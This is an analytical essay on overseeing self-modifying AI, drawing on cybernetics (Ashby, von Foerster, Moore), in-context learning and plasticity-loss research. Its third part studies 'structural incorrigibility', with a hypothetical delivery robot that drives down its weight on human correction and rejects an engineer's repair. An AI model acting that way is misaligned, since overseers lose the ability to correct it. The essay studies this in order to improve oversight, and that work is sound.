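On the first pass the program adds 1 to the total. By the second pass line 1 reads "Add 2", and by the third it reads "Add 3", so the total runs 1, 3, 6, 10, 15. The program never does the same thing twice. Meanwhile the processor repeats one cycle, in which it reads an instruction from memory, carries it out and moves to the next. The instructions sit in memory as numbers, just as the total does, so they are part of the computer's state. If k is the number in line 1, a single fixed rule describes each pass through the program:

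(total, k) → (total + k, k + 1)

Every AI system that runs on an ordinary computer is in the same position. When the model with 27 billion weights edited itself in November 2026, it changed numbers in memory but not the design of the processors. Ashby's argument therefore applies to all self-modifying AI, and the chip's manufacturer publishes the larger rule.

However, the same chip also runs payroll software and chess programs. If sharing a fixed rule made two systems the same in kind, then a payroll program and a self-modifying agent would be too, and "kind" would no longer distinguish between systems. A processor's rule is fixed and fully known, but nearly everything an overseer wants to find out about a system is in its memory.

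### Frozen networks that learn

The weights of a trained network are a more informative fixed rule than a processor's cycle, since they are specific to one system. They still allow plenty of learning. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a small network to play pairs of slot machines. For each game, the researchers randomly chose the two machines' chances of paying out and kept them fixed for 100 pulls. The network's inputs were its last choice, the resulting reward and the pull number. After 20,000 games, the researchers froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new games.

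The frozen network still learned which machine to favour in each new game. The best versions lost less through bad choices than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard algorithms for this problem, but more than the Gittins index method, which is optimal. Without the reward among its inputs, the network did no better than chance.

The weights could not store anything about a new game, so whatever the network learned was in its activations, which the researchers reset before the next game. The activations did the same job as the lamp's counter. Someone watching only the choices would have seen a player change strategy between the first pull and the fiftieth, while the mapping from activations and input to the next activations stayed the same. The learning procedure that ran in the activations was separate from the one that had trained the weights and could differ greatly from it, even in how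 fast it learned. The DeepMind team cites work on networks that learn with constant weights going back to 1990, so this is not a recent discovery about chatbots.

Language models do something comparable when they pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed that the effect of a prompt is mathematically equivalent to a change of weights. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, an *attention* layer combines the current word with the words before it and passes the result to an ordinary layer, which multiplies it by weights. Suppose there is one weight, equal to 3, and the attention layer passes on 2 for a word by itself but 5 for the same word after a prompt. With the prompt, the product is 3 × 5 = 15. Without the prompt, the weight would have to be 7.5 to give the same product (7.5 × 2 = 15), so the prompt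 has the same effect as adding 4.5 to the weight.

In a real network W is a large grid of weights. Let a be the attention layer's output without the prompt, which must not be zero, and let δ be the amount by which the prompt changes that output. The equivalent update is

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

With the numbers above, this update is (3 × 3) × 2 / 4 = 4.5. It is the smallest update that makes up for the missing prompt by matching what enters the rest of the network.

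Dherin and colleagues stress that the computer never carries out this update. The equivalence also holds for any prompt, even in an untrained network with random weights, so by itself it isn't evidence of useful learning. They show that a series of such updates, one for each word of the prompt, can take the form of gradient descent, but they describe this as a consequence of the algebra. They prove a stronger result for a simplified kind of attention with specially chosen weights, where the prompt has exactly the effect of one step of gradient descent on the examples it contains. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) has since extended the theory.

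So Ashby's redescription works in both directions. An observer can turn a changing rule into a fixed one by adding variables to the list, or turn a fixed rule with a prompt into a changing one by removing the prompt from the list. Treating self-modifying systems as a separate class therefore requires a feature that prompts don't share. An edit to the stored weights has such a feature, because it is the same for every later input, while the update equivalent to a prompt differs for each word because a and δ in the formula depend on the word being processed.

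### Can an overseer use the larger rule?

Knowing that a fixed rule exists is not much help to an overseer who can't work anything out from it. With the learning thermostat, which moves its set point halfway to each new figure on the dial, this is easy. The larger rule is

s′ = (s + d)/2

where s is the stored set point and d is the figure on the dial. A number halfway between two others can't lie outside them. If the set point starts at 20° and the dial runs from 10° to 25°, the set point will stay between 10° and 25° forever, whoever lives in the house. No test of the thermostat's present heating rule could have established that, so here the first view gives the overseer something valuable.

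A neural network that edits its own weights would need a much larger table. A lamp whose counter runs up to n has 2n + 1 states, which is seven for a count of three and about two million for a count of a million. A model with 27 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, has 2 to the power of 432 billion possible settings, a number with about 130 billion digits. Ashby knew of this kind of difficulty and wrote a paper, collected in *Mechanisms of Intelligence* (Conant, 1981), on Bremermann's limit, an estimate that a gram of matter can process at most about 10⁴⁷ bits a second. At that rate, a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process about 10⁹² bits, far too few to check such a table entry by entry.

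The system's code is a much shorter description of the same rule. A line of algebra was enough to cover every possible future of the thermostat, but this is usually not possible for a large network. The overseer can then only run the code from one starting point, with one series of inputs at a time, and observe the result.

The inputs are also a problem, because a system that learns from its users changes according to what they type, which depends on the news, their jobs and the system's own earlier replies. To complete Ashby's argument, an observer would have to include all of that in the system. Ashby accepted this consequence. Principia Cybernetica Web records that he and von Foerster both applied the term "self-organizing" to an organism and its environment taken together. That may be right about organisms, but no overseer can inspect an AI system together with everyone who uses it. The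 alternative is to leave the users outside the system and treat what they type as input, much as Turing's models, according to Greif, mostly treated the environment as input from the experimenter. The larger rule then determines only what the system will become if it receives certain inputs. This was enough for the thermostat because the limits held for every position of the dial.

The overseer may also not know that the list is too short. An inspector who watches the lamp for four seconds could certify it as a lamp that blinks. Watching for ten seconds would correct the mistake, but not if the counter ran to a thousand. A record of regular blinking, however long, fits a lamp that will stop at the next flash as well as it fits one that blinks forever. To tell which it is, the inspector has to open the base, and people disagree about whether anyone can do the equivalent with a neural network.

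The lamp that misled the inspector and the frozen network at the slot machines both had fixed rules throughout. An inspector can make the same mistake about any system with memory, so fixed weights alone don't justify testing a system once and relying on the result. Ashby's argument is a good correction for anyone who assumes they do.

The fact that changing rules can be described as a larger set of fixed rules is a poor reason for treating all systems alike. It matters to an overseer how long a change lasts and whether anyone can undo it. When the researchers reset the activations after each game of slot machines, the network returned to exactly the condition in which they had frozen it. Starting a new conversation with a fixed-weight chatbot that keeps no notes has the same effect. A model that has edited its own weights starts its next conversation with the edits in place. Earlier test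 results then describe a model that is no longer running, though it can be restored if someone kept a copy of the old weights. An agent's file of notes also carries changes from one task to the next.

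## Second view: the overseer cannot read the machine from outside

The inspector who opened the lamp's base could read the counter and write down the rule without changing the lamp. Second-order cybernetics holds that observers are seldom so detached. Its best-known exponent was Heinz von Foerster (1911–2002), an Austrian physicist who founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, where Ashby later joined him. Von Foerster argued that no one can work out the rules of some machines, even quite small ones, by studying them only from outside.

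### Two meanings of "second-order"

Around 1968 the anthropologist Margaret Mead gave a talk about the effect of cybernetics on society. Von Foerster had to publish the transcript and couldn't reach her for a title. He thought she had been talking about cybernetics "in a cybernetical way", so he called it "Cybernetics of Cybernetics". Von Foerster (2003), in *Understanding Understanding*, later explained that first-order cybernetics studies the systems someone observes, while second-order cybernetics studies "observing systems", the ones that do the observing.

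Heinz von Foerster attacked the principle that an observer's properties must stay out of a scientific description. He said there would be no description without someone able to observe and describe. His favourite example was the theory of the brain. It takes a brain to write one, so a complete theory would have to explain how somebody came to write it. Asked whether a third-order cybernetics came next, he said it would add nothing new, because second-order cybernetics already studies itself.

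This implies two fairly modest claims about oversight. The overseer and the system affect each other, and the overseer is responsible for choosing what to look at. Von Foerster called objectivity a popular device for avoiding responsibility. An evaluator who reports that a system "passed" has chosen the tests, the pass mark and what counts as part of the system, and someone else might have chosen differently. Both claims apply to a fixed-weight chatbot as much as to a system that rewrites itself.

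Some AI researchers now use "second-order" for something else. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, published in May 2026, Wang and colleagues start from von Foerster's point about the observer, but take its main lesson to be that systems can modify their own control laws. They write a second-order regulator as

R′: H → K(R)

where R is an ordinary regulator, H is the record of how it has performed, and K(R) is the set of control laws that could replace its present one. A coding agent that notices it has issued the same command ten times, and changes its approach, is second-order in this sense. They describe recursive self-improvement, in which agents improve their own methods of improvement, as von Foerster's idea put into practice.

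That formula contains no observer. The learning thermostat, which turns a history of dial movements into a new set point, would satisfy it even with no one observing it. A psychiatrist and a patient who influence each other are a good example of von Foerster's idea, although neither replaces a control law. R′ is also a single mapping from histories to laws, so Ashby's argument that changing rules are part of a larger fixed rule applies to it directly.

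Each meaning comes with a claim that holds independently of the other. Wang and colleagues are right that some failures, such as endless loops of reasoning, start inside the regulator and need something that monitors the regulator itself. Von Foerster's claim about mutual influence also holds, and it matters more when a system learns during use. A chatbot with fixed weights starts every conversation from the same weights, however often an evaluator questions it. If the model learns from its conversations, the evaluator's questions become training data, and later tests may examine a model that earlier questions helped to shape. But neither the presence of an observer nor the ability to change a control law shows that a machine cannot be read from outside. Von Foerster's argument for that is separate and depends on counting.

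### Trivial and non-trivial machines

In a lecture honouring the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, included in the same book, von Foerster (2003) divided machines into trivial and non-trivial ones. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input. If it adds two, 5 always gives 7, however long the machine has sat unused. Another replaces A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A. Anyone who knows that this machine is trivial can work it out in four trials, one for each input. There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible trivial machines with four inputs and four possible outputs for each.

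A non-trivial machine has an internal state as well, which helps to determine the output and can change with each input. Nizami (2020), in *Glanville's 'Black Box'*, quotes a small example of von Foerster's with four keys and two internal states. Two of the keys, U and S, are enough to show the effect, if a lamp stands for the output:

| Internal state | Press U | Press S |
|---|---|---|
| I | Lamp lit, stays in I | Lamp lit, moves to II |
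| II | Lamp dark, stays in II | Lamp dark, moves to I |

If the machine starts in state I, an experimenter can press U a hundred times and the lamp will light every time. Pressing S also lights the lamp, but it moves the machine to state II. If the experimenter then presses U again, the lamp stays dark.

The number of possible machines grows very quickly as inputs and states are added. With four inputs and four internal states, the table has sixteen cells. Each cell holds one of four outputs and one of four next states, which makes sixteen possible entries per cell and 16¹⁶ possible tables, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A computer that checked a million of them every second would need nearly 600,000 years. Von Foerster's own formula counts only the outputs, but he applied it to machines with 24 states and got 6.3 × 10⁵⁷. Checking one machine every microsecond since the beginning of the world, he noted,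 would not have been enough. He called the problem "transcomputational" and concluded that "our ignorance is fundamental".

Ranulph Glanville, a professor of design and a champion of second-order cybernetics, argued in *Machines of Wonder and Elephants that Float through Air* (2003) that an observer may believe a model predicts a non-trivial machine, but the machine's behaviour may later change, and nobody can know whether it will. He concluded that we are "never truly in control" and have to keep learning.

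### The Ashby Box

The Ashby Box, which Ashby built in the 1960s, illustrated the same point. It is a small aluminium case with two switches and two lamps. Each switch can be up or down and each lamp on or off, so there are four inputs and four outputs. Flicking a switch changes the lamps in a way that is very hard to predict. Von Foerster recalled that Ashby gave the box to graduate students who wanted to work with him and asked them to find out how it worked by morning. At six they were still filling in tables, "pale and green". They relaxed when Ashby told them that there were 10¹²⁶ possibilities.

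Von Foerster said that the box had four internal states, which doesn't fit that number, since four states give only 1.8 × 10¹⁹ tables. Thomas Fischer and Andrei Cretu tried to explain the discrepancy in a chapter of *Frictions* (2023), edited by Gómez-Venegas. At any moment the box must be following one of the 256 tables for a trivial machine. If it has 52 internal states, each with its own table, there are 256⁵² combinations, or about 1.7 × 10¹²⁵, which is close to Ashby's figure. Fifty-two is also the number of positions on a rotary switch that was once widely used in telephone exchanges. Fischer and Cretu wired such a switch with randomly chosen tables, so that every flick of an input switch moved it on by one position. They found the result as baffling as the original. They chose not to check their guess by opening the original. Ricardo Uribe, who looked after it for many years, opened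 it only when it needed "a drop of oil".

Controlling the box is a different task from working it out. *Learning the Ashby Box* (Cretu, 2019) argues that gaining and keeping control of it requires an observer that is itself non-trivial and uses the results of its own interactions to "construct, deconstruct and reconstruct its own function". This argument that a fixed overseer isn't enough is as strong as any in second-order cybernetics.

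The machine with the keys U and S shows how far this view is true. Suppose an operator wants to keep the lamp lit and can't see the internal state. A rule that looks only at the lamp will fail, because a dark lamp sometimes requires S and sometimes U. If the rule is to press U when the lamp is dark, a machine in state II stays dark forever. If the rule is to press S when the lamp is dark, the first press moves the machine to state I but leaves the lamp dark, so the operator presses S again. That lights the lamp but sends the machine back to state II, where either key turns the lamp off. An operator who remembers the last key pressed can keep the lamp lit by starting with U and, if the lamp is dark, pressing S once and then only U.

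So an overseer who always gives the same response to the same reading can fail where one with a memory succeeds. The successful operator's behaviour changes, as Cretu requires, but it follows a single written instruction throughout. Cretu's observer also learns a great deal by following an algorithm that its designer fixed before it began observing the box. A memoryless operator fails with the two-key machine even though the machine's table never changes, so an overseer may need to be flexible even when the system doesn't rewrite itself.

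### What an experimenter can find out

One test can rule out many possible machines at once, whereas von Foerster's estimate assumes that someone checks them one at a time. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to find a number between one and a million, because each answer can eliminate half of the numbers that are left. A reading of the two lamps has four possible results, so it can eliminate three-quarters of the possibilities and supply up to two bits of information. Fischer and Cretu calculate that predicting their box perfectly would take almost 422 bits. The table at each of the 52 positions accounts for eight bits, and the current position accounts for the rest. Someone who knew that the switch moved on by one position each time could therefore fill in all 208 cells with 208 well-chosen readings in an evening, even with 10¹²⁵ possibilities. Ashby's students had a harder task because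 nobody had told them what kind of mechanism to look for.

Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, had worked out in 1956 what experiments can reveal about machines of this kind. He proved that an experimenter who knows an upper limit on the number of internal states can identify the machine, provided that it can always get from any state to any other. (Two machines that would respond alike forever count as the same.)

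The reasoning is easiest to follow for a machine that the experimenter can restart. We first group together states that give the same output for every single input. We then split any group in which the same input sends some members to one group and some to another, and repeat until a round produces no new groups. Since n states can form at most n groups, any two states that ever behave differently will do so within n − 1 inputs. Two rival four-state machines have eight states between them, so some sequence of at most seven inputs tells them apart.

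Four possible inputs give 4⁷, or 16,384, sequences of seven. By trying them all and restarting the machine before each one, an experimenter can distinguish it from every other machine with up to four states. That takes 114,688 key presses, or about 32 hours at one per second, and a computer could do it almost instantly. Von Foerster was therefore wrong to treat the large number of tables as proof that a small non-trivial machine is beyond analysis.

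The conditions are demanding, however. Moore also proved that no experiment is conclusive without a limit on the number of states, because some larger machine would have given the same results. The blinking lamp with its hidden counter was an example.

The requirement that the machine can return to any state is harder to meet when the system learns. Nizami quotes Ashby's remark that a learning organism leaves its "unsophisticated" initial state and that no simple manipulation can return it there. After the first lesson, an experimenter can no longer find out how the system would have responded to a different one, unless they can restart from a saved copy.

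Size is the remaining obstacle. A lock with four buttons and a ten-press combination has a fixed table and needs only eleven internal states, one for each stage of progress and one for being open. A burglar who can't see inside may still need more than a million presses, because there are 4¹⁰ combinations and each press can complete at most one of them. A language model has room for vastly more states, and it might behave well until it receives one particular sequence of words. Question and answer alone can't rule this out, so von Foerster's pessimism is justified for systems of this size.

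An overseer doesn't always need the whole table. The Ashby Box has two lamps, so it will never light a third, whatever happens inside. Glanville conflates prediction with regulation when he concludes that we are never in control. A regulator has to keep certain quantities within limits, and under the law of requisite variety it can use the same response in many different situations.

Von Foerster himself showed that an opaque machine can become predictable when its output is fed back to it as input. For example, repeatedly taking the square root of any positive number gives results that approach 1. Similarly, a machine with four inputs, four outputs and four internal states that runs on its own output must start repeating itself within sixteen steps, because it has only sixteen combinations of state and input. An observer could then predict it without knowing its table. But repeated fourth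 roots also approach 1, so the stable result doesn't identify the process behind it. An observer who has seen only the repetition can't tell how the machine would respond to a new input.

### Memory and changing laws

Von Foerster's non-trivial machines model memory, which a chatbot with fixed weights also has within a conversation. Any conclusion that follows from being non-trivial therefore applies to fixed-weight systems too, so it can't distinguish self-modifying systems from them.

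In an earlier lecture, *Form*, von Foerster (1962) described something closer to a self-modifying system. He imagined a die filled with a thick liquid in which a piece of lead hangs exactly in the middle. The die is fair at first, but whenever it comes to rest, the lead sinks a little towards the bottom, which makes the face on top more likely to come up again. A face that comes up often in the early tosses therefore gains a lasting advantage. He said the laws that describe the die "are changing all the time".

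If the list of variables includes the position of the lead, one law covers every toss, as Ashby's argument requires. The die is still harder for an overseer than the machine with two keys, because its early record, though accurate, is bad evidence of how it will behave later, and two identical dice from the same factory could end up favouring different faces. More tosses would eventually reveal the bias, but finding out where the lead is would reveal it sooner.

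In the same lecture von Foerster said that unpredictability depends on the observer. An eclipse can seem a spontaneous act of a supreme being to people who don't know the laws of planetary motion, but a student of astronomy can set a clock by it. He added that machines able to assess their own activity, but ignorant of the constraints that govern it, would boast of their free will. The people who had built in those constraints would respond with "a mild, sympathetic smile". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that all observers are equally ignorant, because the builders know something that the machine and its users do not.

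### Opening the box

Moore did not allow his experimenters to look inside the machine. In a passage that Nizami quotes, Moore called this "a somewhat artificial restriction" and compared it to the difference between a psychiatrist and a brain surgeon. Nizami similarly says that a program can become a black box to the people who wrote it because of effects they didn't expect, but that they can still read the code.

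The company that runs an AI system can read every weight and activation. This is a long way from understanding them, but some uses of the internal state require no understanding. Ashby's students could have predicted the box perfectly with a second one wired the same way and set to the same position. An overseer can likewise predict what an AI system will do by running an exact copy first, as long as the copy gets the same inputs and random numbers. The overseer can also compare today's weights with last month's to see whether anything has changed, or go back to a saved copy and try a different question. Saved copies remove the difficulty that a learning system can't return to an earlier state.

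Fischer and Cretu accept that somebody could open the Ashby Box, but maintain that the things it stands for can never be completely inspected. That is reasonable for minds and societies, which von Foerster cared about most. An AI system on a company's own servers is more like the box, because the company can open it. But the company can't inspect the system's users in the same way, so an overseer can't read from the weights what the system will learn from them next month.

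The description still has to include the observer. Moore allowed that an experimenter may be "experimenting on a system of which he himself is a part", and proposed describing the experimenter as a second machine whose outputs are the first machine's inputs. This makes the table larger, but the two machines can still be described together.

In 1982 Glanville argued that an observer and a black box gradually make sense of each other, and together form a system that is clear from within but a black box to anyone outside it. Nizami objects that Glanville gave two incompatible accounts of this. In the 1982 version, a second observer outside the system can ignore the first and probe the inner box directly. By 2009, the second observer can interact only with the pair as a whole, and Glanville never explained the change. Glanville also wrote that the black box has no inside, while still saying that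 it has a mechanism.

Nizami resolves the problem by arguing that Glanville had moved from trivial machines to non-trivial ones without saying so. If questioning changes neither the box nor its observer, a newcomer can repeat the questions and ignore whoever asked them before. But if it changes both, the newcomer gets a box that the earlier observer has already altered. Nizami adds that a non-trivial machine is itself made of two trivial ones, a table of outputs and a table of next states. Every black box therefore has parts at its centre that always respond the same way to the same input.

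The same distinction matters when an outside auditor checks a company's safety tests. If the model's weights are fixed and each test starts afresh, the auditor can rerun the tests, and it doesn't matter who ran them first. If the model has been learning from the tests, the auditor is examining a model shaped by the company's questions as well as by its training. Nizami concludes that nobody outside can then separate the box from its observer. That may be true of a patient and a psychiatrist, but with an AI model it depends on whether the company kept a copy from before the first test.

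## Third view: a system that changes how it learns is a different object

An auditor with a saved copy of a model can test how it behaves. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang and colleagues accept that such tests are necessary but argue that they are incomplete for a self-modifying system. A test certifies the system's present *policy*, the way it turns situations into actions, but not the learner that will produce later policies. Two learners with the same policy today may respond very differently when someone tries to correct them.

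They want overseers to protect *teachability*. A self-modifying system is teachable if, after any series of changes that its safeguards permit, it can still take in new human information, such as a correction, a new restriction or a different goal, and use it in later decisions. It must also apply what it learns to cases beyond the ones people used to teach it. A system that keeps running its updates but learns each correction as an isolated exception isn't teachable.

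This definition is demanding because it covers every permitted series of changes. A system with one bad series fails to meet it, even if the version in use today learns well.

### Three ways to become hard to teach

A system can lose teachability through what it can represent, its update rule, or its test for accepting changes. Wang and colleagues think current safety methods mostly work on a system's rewards and memory, and so leave these three unprotected. A delivery robot might travel at 6 km/h, the speed at which it completes the most deliveries, and keep adjusting itself to complete more.

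Suppose the robot's map distinguishes pavements near schools from other pavements. If people tell it to slow down outside three schools, it can apply the lesson to every school. Now suppose the robot drops this distinction from its map because it has never affected delivery times. The same three corrections can then teach it to slow down at those three addresses or everywhere, but not near schools in general, because it can no longer represent "near a school".

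For the update rule, Wang and colleagues describe a learner that receives task reward and human correction separately. It edits itself so that the weight on correction shrinks towards zero while the weight on task reward stays high. They give no numbers, but the robot can supply some. Let v be its speed, and suppose the town wants it to travel at 4 km/h. After each delivery the robot sets a new speed:

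v′ = v + a(6 − v) + c(4 − v)

Here a is the weight on task reward and c is the weight on correction. The last term drops out when nobody is correcting the robot. Under regular correction, the speed settles at (6a + 4c)/(a + c). With a = 0.1 and c = 0.4, that is 4.4 km/h. If the robot has cut c to 0.004, the speed settles at 5.92 km/h, and people would have to send a hundred times as many corrections to get the same effect as before. Until the first correction arrives, both versions travel at 6 km/h, so measuring their speed cannot distinguish them.

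The robot may also have a test for accepting changes, such as trying each one for a week and keeping it only if deliveries go up. An engineer notices the problem and proposes raising c back to 0.4. The robot tries this but slows down as people correct it, so it completes fewer deliveries and rejects the repair.

None of this requires the robot to be hostile to people. If it tried random values of c and kept the one that led to the most deliveries, it would end up with a small one, provided that people were correcting it during the trials. Without corrections, c affects neither its speed nor its score. Wang and colleagues suggest that this pressure is general, because correction often gets in the way of whatever a system is trying to maximize. They call the result *structural incorrigibility*, meaning that correction stops working because of how the learner is built, whatever its motives.

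However, the pressure depends on how the system values outcomes. A robot that lost ten deliveries' worth of score for each correction it ignored would have a reason to keep c high. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) shows that an agent built to maximize its reward at each moment has an incentive to modify itself, while one that considers the effects of modification and judges the future by its present utility function does not. This offers some reassurance about agents rewriting their own goals, but an agent that leaves its goals alone won't necessarily let people change them.

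### The experiment

Wang and colleagues illustrate their argument with a small experiment on an artificial classification task. They trained the same kind of model in two ways. The capped learner stopped once its step sizes added up to 2.40, while the uncapped learner continued to 5.76. They then gave both the same limited correction and measured the improvement on held-out correction examples. They also measured the *generalization gap*, the loss on test examples minus the loss on training examples. A large gap suggests that a model has fitted peculiarities of its training examples.

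| Measure | Capped | Uncapped |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | 0.917 ± 0.004 | 0.915 ± 0.005 |
| Accuracy on shifted data | 0.369 ± 0.058 | 0.370 ± 0.053 |
| Generalization gap | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
| Gain from correction | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |
| Gain per unit of change in the weights | 0.0796 ± 0.0520 | 0.0610 ± 0.0390 |

Accuracy barely changed, the gap nearly doubled, and the gain from correction fell by about 12%. A learner just past the cap, at 2.56, had a gain of 0.0047, between the gains of the other two. The averages therefore move in the direction the argument predicts.

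These differences are weak evidence because they are smaller than the spreads. The gap grew by 0.028, with spreads of 0.034 and 0.037. The gain fell by 0.0006, less than a fifth of either spread. A consistent drop within each run could still produce figures like these, but the averages and spreads aren't enough to establish one.

The design is a bigger problem. Both learners followed the same update rule, one for longer than the other. Neither changed what it could represent, reduced its weight on correction or altered a test for accepting changes. Wang and colleagues fairly call the study a toy illustration and don't present it as validation, but it illustrates the effects of training for too long rather than self-modification.

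The idea of a cap comes from a theorem in their 2025 paper, where Wang and colleagues proved that the expected generalization gap is at most

(2LG/m) × M × e^(βM)

where m is the number of training examples, M is the sum of the step sizes, and L, G and β limit how sharply the loss can change. Keeping M small therefore keeps the gap small. But the proof assumes that replacing one training example would leave the schedule of steps unchanged. A learner that sets its own step sizes in close response to its training data falls outside the theorem, and that is the sort of learner the third view is about.

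### Networks with fixed update rules also become hard to teach

Research on *loss of plasticity*, a network's gradual loss of the ability to learn new things, provides much better evidence that a system can stay competent while becoming harder to teach. In forgetting, by contrast, a network loses what it has already learned. Wang and colleagues cite this research to support their view, but people fixed these networks' update rules in advance.

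In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image-recognition networks on thousands of small tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, and the later tasks were no harder than the early ones. At first, the networks classified up to 88% of test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which is a far simpler model. In another experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk. Its performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, although nothing in its surroundings had changed.

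Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the loss of plasticity with a training method that keeps resetting a few little-used units to random values. Penalizing large weights also helped, but in the walking task it kept the weights so small that the robot couldn't settle into good behaviour. Plasticity can therefore have drawbacks, as Wang and colleagues admit.

Language models have the same problem, though larger ones take longer to develop it. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn. At intervals they took a copy of each model and measured how efficiently it learned Vietnamese. Every model eventually began to get worse at this, although the effect was fairly small. They estimated when the decline begins:

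T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where P is the number of weights and T is the number of training blocks, each of five billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A model ten times larger lasts a little under seven times as long. For a billion weights the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens, well beyond the sizes they tested. The three smallest models that they trained on an unchanging mixture of the languages declined as well, so abrupt changes of task aren't the only cause.

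*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for OLMo-1B, a public model with a billion weights. The base model kept improving as its developers trained it on more text. But after further training to follow instructions, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. Models with seven billion weights showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens.

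Springer and colleagues identify a cause that is almost the reverse of the robot's problem. With more initial training, an adjustment of the same size did more damage to what the model already knew. A correction can thus fail by disrupting too much as well as by changing the learner too little. One test that Wang and colleagues propose is to apply a fixed batch of corrections and measure how much the system's outputs or internal representations change. A large change could be a sign of fragility, so the test would also have to check whether the corrections generalized and what the system lost.

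The most direct evidence that ordinary tests can miss these differences comes from Schulz's *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (November 2026). Schulz trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model on a simple button game. Both copies trained on the same answers in the same order, with the same number of rewards, but one copy's rewards always followed a particular sequence of answers, while the other's fell on answers at random. When both then learned a new task, the copy whose rewards had followed a rule learned faster in all 16 pairs, and gained on average 8.67 percentage points more over the first eight updates.

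In an earlier experiment, where the copies chose their own answers, the faster learners started behind their twins on two of the four things they had to learn. Choosing a copy by its score would have meant choosing the slower learner on those two. Schulz could still forecast which copy would learn faster by using the weights to calculate how a training step would change each copy's answers. These were small models playing artificial games, but the result supports the third view in one respect, because present performance was a poor guide to how fast a copy would learn. However, both copies had the same update rule throughout, which is a difficulty for the view.

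Developers' ordinary training choices also affect how well a model learns later. *Weight decay* shrinks a network's weights slightly at every step of training. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that using more of it than usual made models better at learning later tasks, including a safety task. Some of these models had scored worse before this later training. A developer choosing by those initial scores would have unknowingly rejected them for models that learned less well.

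How easily a model learns also depends on what people are trying to teach it. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that training a model back towards its earlier behaviour is easier than continuing to align it. A model could therefore learn quickly in general and still be hard to train in the direction its overseers want. A model that is easy to teach isn't always safe, because anyone who gains access to its training can teach it too.

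### Is this only continual learning?

*Continual learning* is the branch of machine learning that studies systems which keep training as their tasks and data change. Plasticity is one of its standard subjects, so a critic could say that the third view gives an old problem a new name. Wang and colleagues raise this objection and concede much of it. They accept that continual learning can formally describe at least some self-modifications. In the 2025 paper, they explain that a learner which switches update rules is still an online learner, because it defines "a single map from histories to actions or updates".

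That is Ashby's 1962 argument in machine learning terms, so the third view's proponents don't claim that self-modifying systems are exempt from it.

They reply that safety analysis studies a different object from research on continual learning, which usually treats the learning mechanism as fixed or as something engineers control. Keeping a network plastic is an ordinary engineering problem when engineers run the program that resets little-used units. But if the system can bypass that program or choose a different one, an overseer has to examine the program along with everything else, because it is part of what changes.

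This is a good reason to examine the learning machinery, but it doesn't make the system a different kind of thing. Networks with fixed update rules can become hard to teach, and their present scores may not show it. And a robot that can change c but can never set it below 0.3 will always respond to the town's corrections, at least through this route. So knowing whether a system rewrites its update rules isn't enough to tell whether it can be taught.

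If there is a useful line, it falls where a system's weights start to change during use, which is earlier than where Wang and colleagues draw it. A network whose weights stay frozen during use can't lose plasticity during use, so if engineers retrain it in June, they start from the same weights they tested in January. Once the weights change during use, the engineers lose that assurance, even if the update rule is still the one they wrote. Changing the update rule as well makes an existing problem worse.

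Self-modification makes the problem worse in two ways. First, engineers who know the update rule can study how teachability declines under it and plan accordingly, as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did with their formula, but the formula may become useless if the system picks a new rule. Second, the decline is a side effect of training under a fixed rule, whereas a self-modifying system might select changes that weaken correction because those changes raise its score. It might then reject the repair, as the robot did. This second possibility is the most important part of the third view and has the least evidence behind it, since the capped and uncapped learners had no such choice.

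Comparisons of internal dynamics can't fill that gap. *Same World, Differently Given* (2026) compares artificial agents that adjust their own update rate with agents whose rate is fixed, and describes the results as qualitatively distinct. The self-adjusting rate started high and fell as the agents gained experience. The two kinds of agent do differ in how their internal states develop, but they may not differ in how well they take correction.

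The third view does establish that overseers should test how well a system learns from correction, which they now mostly ignore. They can take a copy of the system, give it a fixed number of corrections, and see whether it applies the lesson to new cases. Wang and colleagues also suggest checking whether it can unlearn a chosen behaviour within set limits on examples and computing time. Another warning sign may be that the loss becomes flat in most directions, which leaves gradient descent with little slope to follow. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues (2025) found this flattening before networks failed to learn new tasks.

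Ten corrections would be plenty to tell the two versions of the delivery robot apart. The version with c = 0.4 would slow to 4.4 km/h, while the version with c = 0.004 would still be travelling at 5.95 km/h. But the result applies only to the robot on the day of the test, and the robot could lower c the following week. To call it teachable in Wang and colleagues' sense, the overseer would also need to know how low c can go.

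## Fourth view: change can be overseen if its limits are set beforehand

Suppose the maker of the delivery robot builds it so that it can set c, the weight on correction, only between 0.3 and 1. As long as a, the weight on task reward, stays at 0.1, regular correction will bring the robot down to 4.5 km/h or less, whatever value of c it picks. The town only has to know the limit and have good reason to think it will hold. It doesn't have to predict how the robot will change its update rule next week.

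On the fourth view, an overseer can let a system change as long as fixed limits constrain where the changes can lead. The learning thermostat had such a limit by luck, because its set point could never leave the dial's range, but designers can also build limits in on purpose. The overseer then tries to show that some property holds for the *reachable set*, which is every version of itself that the system could reach under its own way of choosing changes. It may be impossible to work out this set exactly, but showing that the property holds for a larger set that contains it is enough.

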